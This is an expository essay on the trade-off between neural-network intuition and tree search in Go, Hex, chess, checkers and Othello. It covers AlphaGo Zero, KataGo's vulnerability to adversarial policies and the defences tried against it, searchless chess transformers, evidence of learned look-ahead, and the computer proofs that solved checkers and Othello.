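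A network that plays better on its own does not always make search stronger. The network that had improved through self-play beat the original in more than 80% of their games, but AlphaGo searched better with the original. The researchers thought this was because humans choose a more varied set of promising moves. Speed also matters. A larger network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against AlphaGo's own policy network when both played without search, but only 5% when both were used in search, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long.

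AlphaGo gained less and less from extra hardware. With two seconds per move, a second search thread added 190 Elo points, but increasing the number of graphics processors from 176 to 280 added only 28. The 176-processor version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a successor beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 the following March. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

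### AlphaGo Zero: intuition with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, offers the clearest separation of intuition from search in Go. It learned entirely from self-play, used one network for both policy and value, and dropped AlphaGo's rollouts. The researchers also entered the network without search in a tournament, as a separate player that always chose its most probable move.

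The network reached 3,055 Elo on its own and 5,185 with search. The version that had beaten Fan Hui scored 3,144 on this scale, so the new network without search played nearly as well as the old networks with a search on 176 graphics processors. Ratings from the two tournaments can reasonably be compared because both rated that older version almost identically. By that comparison, the raw policy had gained roughly 1,500 points in about two years.

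Search still added 2,130 Elo points, more than it had added to the original AlphaGo. Better intuition evidently did not make search redundant, and may have made each simulation more useful. Taken literally, the gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Nobody plays enough games to check this directly, so the figure relies on a chain of intermediate opponents and on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C.

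### Paying for search once

AlphaGo Zero got its intuition from search. In each position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded what share of the visits each move received. After the game it also recorded the winner. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z the actual result. The network's probability for a move is p(a), and π(a) is the move's share of the visits. The first term teaches the value function who won, and the second teaches the policy to imitate the search.

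In the three-move example, the network initially gave C a probability of 0.01. The search gave C about 75% of the visits, so training pushes the probability towards 0.75. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with C and can spend its simulations on the moves that follow. Those simulations may uncover another improvement, which is then used to train the next network.

The first full run took three days and 4.9 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the run used roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. The resulting program ran on 4 specialised processors and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, which ran on 48. The program rated 5,185 came from a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games.

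For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. A network's accuracy at predicting human moves is therefore an imperfect measure of how well it guides search.

The network took a long time to learn some things from search. Ladders, for example, are long forced chases that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn them early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. Reading a ladder requires following one line of play for dozens of moves, which is easy for a narrow search but apparently hard for a network to do in a single evaluation.

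### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search during play. It used Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size, and because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the general form of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and then varied their searches from 1 to 512 nodes.

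On the nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a network search about fifteen times fewer nodes without losing strength, down to a minimum of one node. At that rate, a network would need about 200 times more training to match with one node its earlier strength with 512. Strength rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute until it approached perfect play, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

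Jones had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less compute than gaining it through training. His explanation for the result is that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise. Whether longer training saves compute overall depends on how much the network will be used. Suppose the original training took as much compute as the searches for a million moves. Training ten times as long takes extra compute equal to nine million moves' worth of search and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the compute for each later move, so it breaks even after about 9.6 million moves.

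The minimum training compute needed for perfect play still grew exponentially with board size, increasing about sevenfold with each extra row and column. Learning moved the exponential growth from play into training, at least on the board sizes Jones tested. A full-size Go board is much larger than any of these.

Later work supports the view that these curves are regular. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) refitted Jones's measurements of search during play with a curve made of several smoothly joined power laws. When fitted to the smaller searches, the curve accurately predicted the strength of play with larger ones.

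Search cannot always make up for a weak policy, however. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a neural policy with a symbolic heuristic on a 13-by-13 Hex board. With search, the neural policy beat its searchless version in 81% to almost 100% of games. But the heuristic won every game against the neural policy, both when neither used search and when both used it at any of the budgets tested.

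### How strong KataGo is

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, uses the same basic method but needs far less computation to train. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that its strongest network at the time played without search at about the level of a top-100 European player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimated that a later network needed 64 visits per move to reach superhuman strength. A decade earlier, Pachi had reached only amateur strength with 100,000 simulations.

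Strong human players can still compete with superhuman Go programs if they get a head start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 valued the handicap at about 17 points (2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while he had five hours per game plus overtime. In the second game he chose a long standard opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that a very large Elo lead can correspond to a modest lead on the board.

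### Positions that beat a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues trained attacker programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During training, the attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by inducing it to pass too early, which made KataGo lose on a technicality of computer scoring. The researchers blocked that error with a simple rule and trained another attacker.

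The second attacker exploits a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Any competent human would see it sooner. The attacker is otherwise a poor player, so playing strength is not transitive here. Amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

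A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones.

Extra search helped, but slowly. The table includes the original attack and later attacks on defended programs. The rows show what each defence withstood, but they cannot be used to rank the defences because the attackers differ.

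| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

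The figures for one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring already forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network, and it recovered to a 47% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The developers added more positions, and Tseng and colleagues found new attacks on the networks of December 2023 and May 2024. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work, gives the 27% figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, so search and training together offered real protection against that attacker. An attack using a larger ring then beat the May 2024 network more than half the time.

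Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. Each new defender learned to beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's compute, still won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 visits. More search was much more effective against another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's compute. That attacker won 81% of games against 512 visits but only 4% against 4,096.

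The third defence was a different kind of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such networks might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it, so convolution cannot fully explain the weakness. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore rings.

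KataGo adopted transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often with the same number of simulations. That is good evidence of stronger ordinary play, but the earlier transformer shows that a network can be strong in ordinary play and still be vulnerable to a trained attacker.

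### Isolated bugs or bad pruning?

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about these attacks, described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that there would always be a new attack, however many errors were fixed.

The evidence falls between the two. Almost every attack that works reliably uses a ring, which suggests the networks lack a single concept. The main exception is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but weakened more with extra search than the ring attacks did. But training on rings has not taught the networks the general idea. They handle the shapes they have seen but fail on variations that humans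 find equally easy. People used KataGo for three years without finding the weakness, so such positions must be very rare in normal games.

The selection formula helps explain why more search helps only slowly. If a move looks worse than the best one by a fixed amount g, it receives about c × P × √N / g of the N visits. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million multiplies the search by about 2,400 but the visits to that move by only about 50. If the refutation lies behind two such moves in a row, visits to the second move grow only about sevenfold. KataGo's search differs in its details, but this square-root growth is consistent with the gradual fall in the attacker's success from 97% to 72%.

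The value network makes this worse. Even when the search tries the saving move, the evaluation may not improve, because the network already rates the ring as safe. The error shows up only once the search tree includes the capture. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* similarly suspected that the attacks push the collapse just beyond what the network can predict.

In Sokoban, mixing 1% of random choice into the policy limited the harm from its blind spots, because the program could recognise a solution once it reached one. AlphaGo Zero's training used a stronger version of this idea, mixing 25% noise into the priors for the first move of each search. The noise makes the search try neglected moves, but it cannot correct a wrong evaluation of the positions that follow. The learned guides therefore discard branches that they cannot evaluate reliably. Programs that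 use them still play superhuman Go because the branches that matter in ordinary games resemble those in their training.

Some pruning in Go is provably safe. In a life-and-death problem, where the question is whether one group of stones can survive, a solver can sometimes prove that no move outside a certain region, called a relevance zone, can change the answer. It can then discard every move outside that zone. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems on the full-size board that such solvers have settled. Each concerns only whether particular stones survive, which is a much smaller question than who wins the game.

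## Chess: strong play with little or no search

Chess programs also have a provably safe way to prune. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering a second one. As soon as it finds a reply that wins a knight for the opponent, it can reject the second move without examining any other replies. This method, alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth, but how much it prunes depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 35 moves in each position, a full search eight moves deep (counting each player's turn as one move) reaches about 2.3 trillion positions. A program that always tried the best move first would reach only about three million. So even traditional programs needed good guidance to order the moves, as well as to evaluate the positions where the search stopped.

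### Fewer positions, more work on each

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 70 million per second for Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, and 80,000 for AlphaZero. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recounts that AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 convincingly while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions.

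These counts understate how much computation AlphaZero used. A later AlphaZero network had 27.6 million weights (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). Such a network applies most of its weights at each of the 64 squares, so one evaluation takes around 1.8 billion multiplications. Stockfish searches roughly a million positions per second on one processor core, or about 3,000 clock cycles per position. AlphaZero's network removed most of the positions from the search, but the program did far more arithmetic in total than Stockfish and needed chips designed for neural networks to do it in time.

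Stockfish later adopted a network that needs much less computation. Until 2020, it evaluated positions with formulas that experts wrote by hand. The new network, called NNUE, came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its first layer adds up a set of numbers for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the numbers for the old square, adds those for the new one and keeps the rest of the sum. The developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions from moderately deep searches, so a quick calculation now approximates the result of a search.

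The network was still slower than the handwritten formulas. Estimates of the lost speed are 39% in *Neural Networks for Chess*, 44% from Lichess, an online chess site, and about half in Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. But Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 Elo points in games with equal thinking time, so more accurate evaluation more than made up for the smaller search. For version 14, Stockfish's developers expanded the network's training data with billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Version 16.1 dropped the handwritten formulas altogether.

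### A network trained to replace the search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without tree search. They took 10 million games from Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions, and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one machine 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates, the largest with 270 million weights in 16 layers. To play, the program scores each legal move with the network and picks the highest-scoring one, without examining any replies.

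The largest model reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against human players on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably, and because the two groups rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. They call the result against humans grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master", which seems the safer term, because online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

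The researchers also ran a tournament between programs and gave a test of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, in which a player had to find every move of the solution.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value function only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value function only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
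| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer cannot have solved 95.4% of the puzzles by memorisation, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. It solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was 171 Elo points weaker in games, and it was about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it. A search of 400 simulations made Leela and AlphaZero more than 400 points stronger than their value functions alone.

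The players differ more on difficult puzzles. Stockfish did best at every level of difficulty, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and then the transformer. Miłosz and colleagues report that a newer Leela network, playing without search, solved 93.9% of a representative sample of 100,000 puzzles, but only 60% of those rated 2400 or higher.

The transformer had some characteristic failures:

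- It sometimes failed to finish won games. The training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the program could wander between different winning plans. The researchers' remedy was to let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them scored above 99%. The player with the 2895 rating therefore had some help from search, though only in positions it was already winning.
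- It could not detect that a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input left out the earlier moves. The researchers added a rule for this too.
- Most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game it captured a pawn with a bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance.

The smallest model also played worse from unfamiliar openings. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

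### Leela's newer networks

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a Leela network that plays better than the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues and uses much less computation. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares matter to one another in a given position, such as those a rook's move apart. It was trained to imitate the results of searches that visited 600 positions per move. When it plays its most probable move, it is rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the transformer, and it uses 7.6 billion operations per move instead of 427 billion.

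The same network reaches 2,466 if it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, almost equal to the 2,470 that AlphaZero scored with 400 simulations. The figures come from different tournaments, but the 270-million-weight transformer is rated 2,299 on both scales. The network does about a fifth as much arithmetic as AlphaZero, counted in the same way. Because it is a better network, it can evaluate perhaps twenty positions instead of searching several hundred.

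Search still adds a great deal. Monroe and colleagues found that the network was 278 Elo points stronger than an older Leela network of similar size when both played without search, but only a little over 100 points stronger inside the full program. Some of its better judgement probably duplicated what search already found, although frequent draws between strong programs also shrink rating differences. The improved Leela won three tournaments that included Stockfish, but Stockfish remains ahead over many more games. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

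A network that learns to imitate search may still have room to improve when it plays without search. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained Leela's network further on games it played against itself with no search. Their best versions gained about 17 Elo points and raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. A version trained on puzzles alone reached 96.8% puzzle accuracy but lost about 258 Elo points, so puzzle accuracy can be a misleading measure of playing strength.

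### Look-ahead inside the network

A program that plays without tree search can still do some look-ahead within its network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in an earlier Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

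In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that evaluated only the first move would be unlikely to store anything important about h4. To test whether the network stored such information, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the correct answer, and recorded the network's internal activity on the changed position. They then copied the activity at one square in one layer into a run on the original position. If the output changed a lot, the network was relying on information at that square.

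They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. Replacing the tenth layer's activity at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the destination of the first move and the square they had altered. It averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

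Two further interventions traced how the network uses this information. In the twelfth layer, one component often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. Other components follow the movement patterns of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers stopped the rook components from passing on information from its destination, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test.

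Finally, they trained a simple probe to read the third move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes of a network with random weights. Probing alone shows only that the information is present, but the interventions show that the network uses it.

The evidence covers one line of play in difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. The puzzles also contained unusually many sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not capture on the destination square of the first move. These players do not use tree search, but they probably look ahead in at least some positions.

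Internal look-ahead also does not always determine the move. According to Miłosz and colleagues, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that in some puzzles the same network's middle layers favour the winning move, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one.

### A fixed amount of computation

A tree search can continue for as long as the position requires, but a network of fixed size does about the same amount of computation for every position. Information also has to pass through the layers in order. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the third move mattered most around layers 10 and 11, and its influence reached the first move around layer 12, with only three layers left. A network may still solve much deeper problems by recognising a familiar pattern, but it cannot work through an arbitrarily long unfamiliar line.

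Results on forced checkmates fit this account. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's newer network without search and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved the mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer puzzles offer more chances for error, so some decline is inevitable. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each success rate by the one above it. A correct first move in a mate in five leaves a mate in four, so the ratio estimates how often the first move is correct, though only approximately, because the puzzles at each length are different. The first move evidently becomes harder to find as the mate gets further away.

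When the network failed, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time. For a mate in five, the network typically gives the whole solution a probability of about 0.16, so sampling moves from it would find the solution in about six attempts. That is a very small search by the formula from Sokoban. However, the program would also need to recognise the right line and check the opponent's other defences, which the puzzle leaves out.

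Adding layers does not always improve puzzle accuracy. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks with the same number of weights but different depths. Accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The deeper networks had narrower layers, so the test does not rule out a benefit from making a network both deeper and larger.

### Better software on old hardware

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with a supercomputer containing 480 specialised chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a 2019 experiment that slowed Stockfish 8 down to find the weakest hardware on which it would still match Kasparov's rating of about 2850. An ordinary desktop computer from 1994 was enough. The post estimates that better software had reduced the computing power needed for a given playing strength by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

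Stockfish 8 did not yet use a neural network, so this saving came from handwritten heuristics and better search methods. On old machines, Leela needed roughly twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, because running a large network even once takes a lot of computation.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse experiment. Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a computer of its time. On modern hardware it lost almost all of its 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and drew 18, which puts it at about 2689. Faster hardware therefore closed only 274 of the 1,215 points between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one.

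The share of chess progress credited to hardware depends on which program runs on it, so the 23% figure can't be taken as hardware's overall share. Stockfish 8 gained about 550 points between the 1994 desktop and a 2019 machine, twice as much as Rebel gained from a broadly similar upgrade, because modern software makes better use of extra computing power.

### What a straight line means

Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of 31 chess programs, from 1957 to 2019, with the computing power they used. On average, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers attribute the rest to other causes, such as better algorithms.

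That division understates software's contribution. Later programs had both faster computers and better methods, and a line fitted across different programs cannot separate the two. Stockfish 8 alone gained about 174 points per tenfold increase between the 1994 desktop and the 2019 machine. A single program also gains less from each doubling as its search grows. For Houdini 3, another strong program, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 points, and doubling it from two million to four million added 79. Further search may find fewer improvements at that level, or draws may hide them.

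We would expect a straight line if each extra move of depth multiplied the work by a constant and added a constant number of points, but the line alone does not determine either constant. A gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in work would mean 188 points for each extra move of depth if the effective branching factor were six, and 73 if it were two. A better guide could lower the branching factor or reduce the work by a constant factor at every depth. The comparison with Deep Blue suggests that software did the latter.

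The logarithm also comes partly from the rating scale. A gain of 242 points multiplies the ratio between a player's expected score and its opponent's by about four. That ratio therefore grows roughly as computing power to the power 0.6, and a thousandfold increase in computing power multiplies it by about 65. Returns to computing power appear to diminish much more steeply in Elo than in the ratio of scores.

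The line is a practical warning to anyone who owns a particular program that gaining strength through search alone takes exponentially more computation. It cannot prove that so much search is necessary, because it records only what existing programs achieved. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play takes exponential time in the worst case when chess is extended to boards of any size. Their theorem does not apply to the ordinary board, which is a single finite problem, and it does not settle how well a program can play without being perfect.

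## Solving checkers and Othello: proof costs more than good play

By 1996 the checkers program Chinook was much stronger than any human player, but its developers needed eleven more years to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) distinguished three meanings of "solved". The public thought checkers was solved when Arthur Samuel's program beat a self-proclaimed master in the early 1960s. Chinook had solved it in practice by being the best player in the world. The third meaning was a proof of the result under perfect play, for a game with 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

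Proofs also differ in how much they establish. A weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it, while a strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

### The smallest possible proof

Chess programs use alpha-beta search to skip moves that cannot change the result. It skips the most when the program tries the best move first. A perfect guide would always pick that move first, so it shows how far intuition could shrink the search.

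Suppose that every position offers b moves and every game lasts d moves. Proving the game's value takes two guarantees. One is that the first player can get at least that value. This requires only one move at each of the first player's turns, but it must cover all b replies at each of the opponent's turns. The opponent has d/2 turns, rounded down, so the guarantee covers b^⌊d/2⌋ final positions. The other guarantee is that the opponent can prevent anything better. It must cover every move by the first player, who has d/2 turns, rounded up, so it covers b^⌈d/2⌉ final positions. Exactly one line of play belongs to both guarantees, namely the one in which both players follow their strategies. The smallest proof therefore has

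b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves. A program that skipped one of them could not rule out that it held a result that broke a guarantee. The Chess Programming Wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961 (not the Levin of Levin tree search), but it is usually associated with Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*.

If every position has ten moves and every game lasts eight moves, the full tree has 100 million leaves. A proof of the game's value must show that one player can get at least that value and that the other can hold them to it. Each guarantee needs 10,000 leaves, and the two share one, so the smallest proof has 19,999. Lecture notes by Sturtevant (2013) estimate that a search with average move ordering examines b^(3d/4) leaves, where b is the number of moves per position and d is the length of the game. That is a million leaves here, about 50 times as many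 as a perfect guide would need, and no guide can need fewer than the perfect one.

Perfect intuition halves the exponent, so the effective branching factor falls from b to √b, or from 10 to about 3.2. In Sokoban, a good enough policy can bring it close to one, because the program chooses every move. In a game, the opponent chooses half of the moves, and a proof has to cover the opponent's bad moves as well as the good ones. A perfect player of the eight-move game makes only four decisions. If the game is twice as long, the player makes eight decisions, but the smallest proof grows to about 200 million leaves. For Go, the smallest proof would have around 10¹⁸⁰ leaves.

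### Why real proofs can be smaller

The formula assumes that all lines of play have the same length and that no two reach the same position. Neither is true in real games. Different move orders often lead to the same position (a transposition), and a program that stores its results needs to solve that position only once. Some lines also end early, and some positions leave the opponent only one legal reply.

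Proof-number search, which Victor Allis and colleagues introduced in 1994, favors lines where the opponent has few replies. It gives each unsolved position a proof number, the smallest number of leaves that the program must still solve to prove a win there. When the prover is to move, this is the lowest proof number among the positions it can move to, because one winning move is enough. When the opponent is to move, it is the sum of the proof numbers after each reply, because the prover must answer every reply. If one move allows two replies and another allows thirty, and nothing else is known about them, their proof numbers are 2 and 30, so the program tries the first, though a strong player might well prefer the second.

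A general argument can prove who wins without listing lines of play. In Hex, suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. Hex cannot end in a draw, so the first player must have a winning strategy on a board of any size. The argument doesn't show what that strategy is, and nobody knows one for large boards.

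### Checkers

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, describe a proof that combined a search forward from the start of the game with a database built backward from the end. They computed the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, deriving each new result from earlier ones. The database held 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so most games soon get down to ten pieces, where the forward search could stop.

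A program called the manager built the proof tree from the starting position, using proof-number search to decide which positions needed solving. It sent each one to Chinook, which searched for about 15 seconds with alpha-beta. If that didn't settle the result, a second program ran proof-number search for 100 seconds.

Chinook's evaluation function helped to plan the proof but could not count as part of it. The manager first treated any position with a high enough score as a win and any with a low enough score as a loss. After completing a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and searched further wherever a score no longer met it. It repeated this until only proven results remained. The researchers also started the manager with a line of play that human experts considered best.

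The proof covered 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings because the others were duplicates or irrelevant to the result. Proving a single opening would have been enough to show that Black's first move 12–16 does not win, but human analysts and the preliminary computer analysis both thought Black was winning in it, so the team proved seven other openings instead.

The manager sent about 15.1 million positions to the solvers, and the final proof tree needed only 3.3 million of them. Sending only those would have reduced this part of the work by a factor of 4.6. That figure leaves out savings inside each solver's search, and a different proof might have been smaller still. But the figure suggests that the manager's guidance was already fairly close to the best possible for the proof it found.

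### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. The checkers team worked backwards from final positions, but Othello has far too many of them because the board fills up during the game. No game can last more than 60 moves, though, and a program can search the last part to the end.

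Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations as one position and leaving out positions with no legal move. The Othello program Edax evaluated each for ten seconds, or longer if the result looked close. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw.

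All 2,587 predictions were correct, but confirming them required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Solving each one meant searching about a billion positions on average. A single 3-gigahertz processor core would take about 1,300 years to do this at the speed Takizawa reports for Edax.

| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 5 × 10²⁰ | about 10²⁸ |
| Smallest proof without transpositions or early endings | about 10²¹ leaves | about 2 × 10²⁹ leaves |
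| Positions searched forwards | about 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Positions in the endgame database | 3.9 × 10¹³ | none |

The Othello figure in the second row assumes ten moves per position and 58 moves per game. The checkers figure comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who assumed eight choices at each of 47 moves and no choice when capturing. The checkers figure exceeds the number of possible positions, so a proof of that size would have to visit many positions repeatedly. The actual Othello search had an effective branching factor of about 2.1 over 58 moves, well below the formula's √10, evidently because transpositions and narrow lines made the search much smaller.

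Edax was less reliable on lopsided positions. Much of the search went into positions where its estimate already gave one side a clear advantage, and some of these took a very long time to search. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation function makes large systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. A proof has to settle these positions even though a player can ignore them, and he suggests retraining the function to handle them.

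### Networks trained to prove

A network trained by self-play has the same weakness. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning*, point out that programs like AlphaZero learn from games in which both sides play well, while most positions in a proof follow bad moves by the losing side. Training also doesn't reward a quick win more than a slow one, even though a solver may need far more search to verify the slow win.

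In *AlphaZero-Based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving*, Wu, Shih and colleagues (2022) changed AlphaZero's network to estimate the logarithm of the number of positions a solver must examine to prove a win. This proof cost network learns from self-play games in which the winning side tries to keep that number as low as possible. It solved more test problems than AlphaZero networks did in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and in 9-by-9 Killall-Go.

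Killall-Go is a variant of Go in which Black begins with two stones and must stop White from keeping any group alive. For the 2023 work, the researchers used a 7-by-7 board and continued to train the proof cost network while the proof was running. The trainer repeatedly played practice games from positions the solver was working on. The network might become less accurate on positions the solver had already settled, but this did no harm because the proof tree stored their results.

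They compared continued training with a fixed proof cost network on 16 openings, using nine graphics processors in both cases. Continued training reduced the total number of positions from 62.1 billion to 13.5 billion and the total time from 11.8 days to 2.8. The four easiest openings took about as long as with the fixed network, while the largest reductions in positions were around sevenfold.

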